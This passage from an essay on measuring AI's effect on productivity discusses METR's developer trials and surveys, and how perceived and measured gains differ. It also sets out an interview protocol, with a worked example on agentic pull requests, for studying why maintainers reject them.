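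Yet the 19% figure also came from developers' reports, because they recorded how long each task took. Becker and colleagues had screen recordings of much of the work and labelled 143 hours of them to see how the developers spent their time. The developers reported task times accurately enough for the trial to use, but they misjudged how working with AI compared with working without it, a comparison the trial made through random assignment.

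METR has since tried to get better answers with more careful questions. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. This is the survey in which the median gain was threefold for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. METR asked about value in three ways:

- How long would it have taken you to deliver last month's value without AI?
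- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The first and last of these questions should give matching answers. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to deliver last month's value should also say that she would have produced half of it in one month. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers, so the wording alone affects the estimate. Respondents also estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025, which falls within the period when METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The survey asked different people, and asked about value rather than time, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a reason for caution.

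METR gives other reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, though their work may also differ from other people's. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

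The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large perceived gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value of the work. METR suggests that future surveys make the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about their company's employees, because they might be less biased than the employees. That seems worth trying, although managers also haven't seen how the same month would have gone without AI.

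### What METR learned by asking

The best argument for interviews comes from METR's second trial. Developers told METR (2026) that they were withholding some tasks. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial's data couldn't have revealed that tasks were being withheld, because those tasks were never recorded. Without the interviews and surveys, METR might have taken its small estimated speed-up as a fair measure of AI's effect.

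Developers' reports that they withheld tasks deserve more trust than their estimates of time saved because they describe deliberate actions. A developer who says she withheld a task because AI would cut it from 20 hours to 2 probably knows that she withheld it, even if her estimate of the time saved is wrong.

METR's explanation of the change warrants more caution. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that developers withheld more tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay also contributed. Expectations and pay both changed between the two trials, so to separate their effects, developers would have had to judge how they would have behaved at the old rate. METR could test the effect of pay by randomly offering some developers the higher rate. METR also could not determine from the interviews how far the missing tasks had biased its estimate.

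### An interview protocol

Suppose a model predicts that maintainers will reject large agentic pull requests, and researchers want to know whether size is the reason. Before the first interview, they write down the main possible reasons, such as size, bugs, duplicate work or a dislike of AI, and the evidence they would expect to find if each were true.

They then choose cases that the model got wrong as well as cases it got right. A large change that somebody merged anyway may reveal what makes size tolerable, and a small one that somebody rejected may reveal a cause that the model lacks. In this invented example, they interview maintainers about ten pull requests chosen at random from each group:

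| Prediction | Outcome | Pull requests | Interviews | Size affected the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged | 700 | 10 | 1 |
| Merged | Rejected | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Rejected | Merged | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 150 | 10 | 8 |

Size mattered in 35% of the 40 interviews. If the researchers had studied only the rejections that the model predicted, it would have seemed to matter in 80% of cases. Weighting each group by its number of pull requests gives about 23%. This is the best estimate for all 1,000 pull requests, but it is rough because there were so few interviews.

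Interviews should take place within a few days of the decision, with the pull request on screen. The interviewer goes through the record in order and asks what the maintainer did at each point before asking why. *A first person access* (Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence for this kind of guidance. The study repeated an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped the option people had chosen for one they had rejected. In the original experiment, people failed to notice 79.6% of the swaps and explained a choice they hadn't made. When an expert interviewer helped participants describe their choice, they detected 80%. The result may not carry over to decisions made days earlier, so the delay should be kept short.

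The interviewer shouldn't know what the model predicted or which explanation the researchers favour. *Neurophenomenology revisited* describes a similar precaution, the "double blind interview", in which the interviewer hasn't seen what the participant saw and so is less likely to suggest an answer. A fixed list of follow-up questions that covers the rival explanations equally also helps.

| Poor question | Problem | Better question |
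|---|---|---|
| Did you close this because it was too big? | Suggests the answer | What did you do between opening this pull request and closing it? |
| Why do you reject agents' work? | Invites a general theory | What were you looking at when you decided to close this one? |
| Would a smaller change have been better? | Easy to agree with | If you had received only these two files, what would you have done next? |
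| So size was the main problem? | Seeks agreement | When did you last merge a change this large, and what was different? |
| How much time did the agent save you? | Asks for an outcome nobody observed | Which parts did the agent do, and what did you have to redo? |

When researchers ask a maintainer what she would have done if she had received only two files, her answer is a prediction, so they should check it against what she has done. If she says she would have merged a smaller change, they can look for small changes of the same kind that she rejected. They should also look for evidence against her account in the timestamps and, if she agrees to share them, her messages. For example, if she says she read every file but the timestamps show that she closed the pull request after 40 seconds, she has probably misremembered.

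Finally, two people classify the answers independently, using transcripts with the outcome and the model's prediction removed, because someone who knows that a pull request was merged may read a neutral remark as approval. Their agreement shows only that they read the evidence in the same way. Peralta and colleagues had two people classify each rejection, and their agreement was about 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but they couldn't explain the rejections for which the records gave no reason.

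### Interviews before, during and after a trial

Interviews before a trial can improve its design. If maintainers say they skip the description and go straight to the test results, and screen recordings show the same, a trial of longer descriptions may not be worth running. If they describe searching for how the agent tested its code, the treatment should include that information. Researchers can also ask which tasks or projects people would keep out of the trial, and why, while the rules can still change.

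During a trial, interviews can uncover problems that don't show up in the main data, such as withheld tasks or people using AI when they shouldn't. But the interviews can also change behaviour. A maintainer who has just discussed descriptions for half an hour will probably read the next one more carefully. The researchers could limit these interviews to a few projects that follow the same procedure but don't count towards the main result.

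After a trial, interviews can help to explain the result. Maxwell quotes a standard textbook on experiments, by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which accepts that experiments are good at describing the consequences of a treatment but less good at clarifying how it works and under what conditions. Becker and colleagues used interviews, surveys and screen recordings to look for the causes of the slowdown in METR's first trial, but they had no clear answer for ten of the 21 explanations they examined.

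Researchers shouldn't use later interviews to decide what to include in the main comparison. Suppose a trial finds no effect of structured descriptions, and the researchers repeat the analysis using only the pull requests whose descriptions the maintainers remember reading. A structured description may be easier to remember, especially if it persuaded the maintainer, so this selection could make structured descriptions appear beneficial.

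Interviews also can't establish the size of an average effect. Suppose maintainers merge 700 of 1,000 pull requests with short descriptions. Researchers ask about 20 of the 300 rejections, chosen at random, and in 12 cases the maintainer says a structured description would have changed her mind. If the same share of all 300 would have been merged, the merge rate would rise by 180 merges, or 18 percentage points. If half of those maintainers are wrong, the gain is 90 merges, or 9 points. But fuller descriptions might also reveal problems in some of the 700 pull requests that were merged. If maintainers rejected 15% of those, they would lose 105 merges and gain 90, and the merge rate would fall by 1.5 points. A trial would measure the net change without relying on maintainers' guesses about descriptions they never saw.
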